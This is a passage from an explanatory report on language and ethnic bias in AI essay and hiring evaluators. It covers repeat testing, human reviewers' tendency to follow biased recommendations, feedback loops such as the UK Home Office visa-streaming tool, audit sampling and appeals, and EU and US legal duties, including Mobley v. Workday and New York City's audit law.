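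The gap can also shrink without the evaluation becoming fairer. A model that gives nearly everyone the same score has no gap, as happened with one of Guo and colleagues' models. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) warns that editing a model's activations can appear to reduce bias because the model declines to answer more often. The organisation should therefore report the gap together with the spread of scores, the average error for each language and the number of texts that received no score.

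One training run is not enough to show whether a repair worked. On one of Wang and colleagues' questions, the repaired models had an average extra gap of only 0.001 points, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 0.017. A builder who trained once could have seen a gap larger than the original 0.013 and abandoned a repair that worked. A lucky run could also have led a builder to keep a repair that had failed.

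The final test should use the real instructions, rubric and surrounding details, because such details made the anti-bias instructions fail in Karvonen and Marks's experiment. It should include the groups that the repair was not designed for, and cover written comments as well as scores. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' test of AI reviewers, overall ratings barely differed between native and non-native versions of a paper. But the AI reviewers praised the presentation of the native versions more often, by 3.0 percentage points, and criticised it less often, by 2.4 points. An area chair may still act on those comments.

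## Human review, appeals, monitoring and legal duties

Even a repaired evaluator makes mistakes, and most organisations rely on a person to catch them. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Human review works only if reviewers overrule the software when it is wrong.

### How far people follow biased advice

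Wilson and colleagues had 528 people in the United States shortlist candidates for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant saw five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated race, and other raters had judged the four qualified work histories about equally good. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose either two white men and one non-white man, or one white man and two non-white men.

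The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. In the moderate condition, the AI favoured either white or non-white candidates, about as strongly as real LLMs had favoured white candidates in the researchers' own tests. In the severe condition, it recommended only white or only non-white candidates. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose a white majority, based on 1,526 scenarios.

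| AI recommendations | Well-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Evenly split | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| White candidates only | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured non-white candidates | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9.3% | 13.8% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, participants followed it almost exactly. For well-paid jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. When the bias was severe, participants went against it in only 9 to 15% of scenarios. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for a well-paid job when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

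Some participants first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. They tended to choose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment probably overstates how passive a recruiter would be. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they could not see a pattern of bias in one set of five résumés. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared manual, AI-driven and combined recruiting on a real platform and concluded that human oversight matters for reducing gender bias. But a marker who sees a low score beside an essay with missing articles may be more inclined to trust the software than the experiment's participants were, because the errors seem to justify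 the score.

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the software's score, and for a second person to settle large disagreements. This saves less labour, so an organisation may reserve it for borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. It should also count how often reviewers change a score. A very low rate, such as two in 500, could mean that the software is very accurate or that reviewers are approving its scores without properly checking them. The organisation can find out which by adding some deliberately wrong scores, counting how many the reviewers catch, and correcting the rest before anyone receives a result.

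### When decisions become training data

Reviewers who follow the software also affect its next version through a feedback loop, in which the organisation trains that version on records that include the current system's decisions. A penalty can persist this way, as in the earlier example, where a model trained on biased scores left a gap of 0.32 points between two groups.

Suppose the organisation replaces its biased raters with entirely fair ones, but the new raters see the model's score and adopt a share, a, of its deductions. Unlike the old raters' penalty, which fell on people, the new one falls on the style marker itself. The next model can see the marker in every text, so it reproduces everything the raters adopted:

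gap after n rounds of retraining = 0.32 × aⁿ

If raters adopt 90% of the deductions, the gap is still 0.21 after four rounds and takes seven rounds to halve. If they adopt half, it is 0.02 after four rounds. Even after nobody holds the old prejudice, its effect therefore fades faster when raters judge more independently.

Rejection makes the problem worse because an applicant who never gets the job cannot show that she would have done it well, so the records contain only the software's low rating of her. She may have no better chance with other employers. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports that 90% of US employers use AI to sort applicants, and most of them rely on the same few vendors.

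### The Home Office's visa-sorting tool

The best-known legal challenge to such a loop concerned the "streaming tool" that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used from 2015 to sort visa applications. According to *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* by Foxglove, a legal campaign group, the tool gave each application a traffic-light risk rating and automatically gave red to a secret list of nationalities. Foxglove brought the case with the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), they argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational under common law.

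Foxglove also described a feedback loop in which past discrimination fed into the program and reinforced later discrimination. The claimants' barristers argued that the Home Office encouraged officials to rely on the ratings, and that officials tended to look for reasons to confirm them (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020).

An example shows how such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose officials should refuse 10% of applicants from every country, and normally do, but one year, by chance, they refuse 12% from one country. The tool gives a red rating to any country with an overall refusal rate above 11%, and officials refuse 18% of applicants with a red rating because they are more suspicious of them.

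| Year | Refused that year | Overall refusal rate with the tool | Overall refusal rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 18% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 18% | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 18% | 16.5% | 10.5% |

The applicants have not changed, but each year's records seem to justify the red rating more strongly. Without the tool, the chance result would have faded. The Home Office could not discover the error from its own records, because people who are refused visas never get to visit and go home on time.

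The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool from 7 August 2020, before the case reached a hearing. It promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in redesigning the tool, and to publish assessments of the effect on equality. Personnel Today's *Home Office scraps racist immigration algorithm* reports that the department's lawyers said this did not mean it accepted the allegations. No court ruled on the allegations, so the evidence for the loop is the claimants' account. The tool also used nationality directly, while an essay scorer would have to infer it from the writing.

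### Random exemptions, retests and appeals

An organisation can break the feedback loop by exempting a random share of cases from automated screening. The software still scores them, but people who never see the score make the decision. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications a year, its software rejects 80%, and it exempts 5%. About 200 of the 250 exempted applicants would have failed the screening. If reviewers find 20 of those 200 good enough to interview, about 10% of the software's rejections are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 14%.

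Collecting this evidence requires extra reviewing and some wasted interviews. A language group that makes up a tenth of applicants would supply only about 20 of the 200 cases each year, so the employer may need several years of data, or a larger exempted share, to check that group. When the employer adds the exempted cases to the next training set, each one that the software would have rejected should count 20 times, because it stands for 20 similar applicants.

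Testers should retest the system after every change, including changes that seem cosmetic. When Chen and Xiao switched Llama 3.1 from a plain prompt to the chat format its developer had tuned it for, the share of comparisons in which the stronger applicant scored higher rose from 62% to 78%. For Gemma 2, the same switch doubled that share from 29% to 58% but made the model's decisions less stable. Testers need a fixed set of texts that never enters training, so that a change in the results must come from the system. An organisation that uses a vendor's model should also ask for notice before each update.

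Automation can make frequent retesting affordable. For *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of them at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used LLMs to write neutral résumés and then add one sign at a time of a candidate's sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. They ranked the versions for five jobs and calculated nine measures of fairness. Score changes stayed within the set limits for every group, but a measure of changes in rank gave borderline results, which an employer monitoring only average scores would have missed. The neutral version also produced a borderline result, so a warning from such a test is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove bias.

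Appeals catch errors that tests miss, but only for people who suspect an error and feel able to complain. Second-language writers may appeal less often because they assume their English was at fault and because they must write the appeal in English. A low appeal rate from one group is therefore poor evidence that the system treats that group well. The organisation should tell people that software took part in the decision, accept a short appeal without requiring a reasoned argument, and give the work to a marker who sees neither the first score nor the appeal. It should record the results by language group and compare them with the random sample, since people who appeal are not typical of everyone assessed.

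Both comparisons need data on writers' first languages. The organisation should store this data separately from the applications, under a code, and let only the people who run the audits link the two. It should also set a date for deleting the language data.

### The EU's rules for education and employment

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists high-risk uses of AI. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. In employment, they include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Software that marks school essays or ranks CVs is therefore normally high-risk, unless it performs only a minor task that does not materially influence the decision. The status of AI-writing detectors for coursework is less clear, because the Act refers to behaviour "during tests". The list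 does not mention peer review of research papers, so the Act's duties for high-risk systems would generally not apply to a conference's AI reviewer.

Several of the duties address the problems described above. Under Article 10, the developer must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint competent overseers, monitor its operation and tell people that it plays a part in decisions about them. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by such a decision a right to an explanation.

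None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports. Under the Act's transitional rule, most systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have a separate, later deadline.

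Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. When such a decision is allowed, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as a solely automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. An organisation whose reviewers simply approve the software's scores should therefore not assume that it is exempt from Article 22.

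Article 10(5) of the 2024 text of the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. First language is not on the EU's list of sensitive data, but it can reveal ethnic origin, which is on the list, so an organisation would be wise to follow the same conditions when processing it. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have extended the permission to other AI systems, and anyone relying on the permission should check the amended text.

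### National origin and test scores in US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not mention language, but the regulation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, has long treated a group's linguistic characteristics as part of its national origin. An employer can break the law without intending to discriminate if it uses a neutral practice that disproportionately excludes one group and that the job does not require, which is called disparate impact. So an employer that may lawfully demand polished English from a press officer may break the law by demanding it from a laboratory technician.

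Federal guidelines include a common test for possible bias, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer interviews 30% of native speakers and 20% of Korean speakers, the ratio is 0.67, below that threshold. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, but an executive order cannot change the statute, and applicants can still sue. Title VI of the same Act bars discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes, including schools, but a 2001 Supreme Court decision lets private plaintiffs sue under it only for intentional discrimination.

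The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also limits how an employer may repair a biased evaluator. It prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cutoffs, based on national origin or the other protected characteristics. Adding 0.32 points to every Korean applicant's score would probably break this rule, even if it exactly cancelled a proven penalty. Rescoring the past work and retraining the model is safer because the new model scores every applicant with the same formula. Courts have not settled whether a fairness penalty in the training objective counts as an adjustment, or whether every automated CV score is a "test".

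### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on automated screening is still at a procedural stage. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. It accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Vendors as well as employers may therefore be liable.

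In the complaint, Mobley also alleges a feedback loop, in which one tool can observe that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend them less often. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. In *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Judge Rita Lin let applicants over 40 join the age claim together. She held that the claim concerned the software's part in the decision, so it did not depend on the software rejecting anyone by itself.

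More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In September 2026 the plaintiffs requested nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, and on 10 November Workday opposed them and asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that employers make the decisions, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. If that is right, it illustrates how hard it is to prove or disprove bias without records of which groups applicants belong to.

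Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminated. None of the proposed classes concerns national origin or language. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes to the complaint she had allowed. That ruling therefore does not decide whether such a claim could succeed.

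### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law does not require results for national origin, first language, age or disability.

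This omission can hide a large penalty. Suppose a tool selects 20% of white applicants, 10% of Korean applicants and 30% of Indian applicants who have used English since childhood. If the Korean and Indian groups are the same size, the audit shows a selection rate of 20% for Asian applicants and a perfect ratio of 1.0. The audit would also group Russian speakers with native English speakers as white.

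The city's rules also cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can avoid the audit by treating the score as one factor among several, but participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed recommendations they were free to ignore. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Mills also reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.
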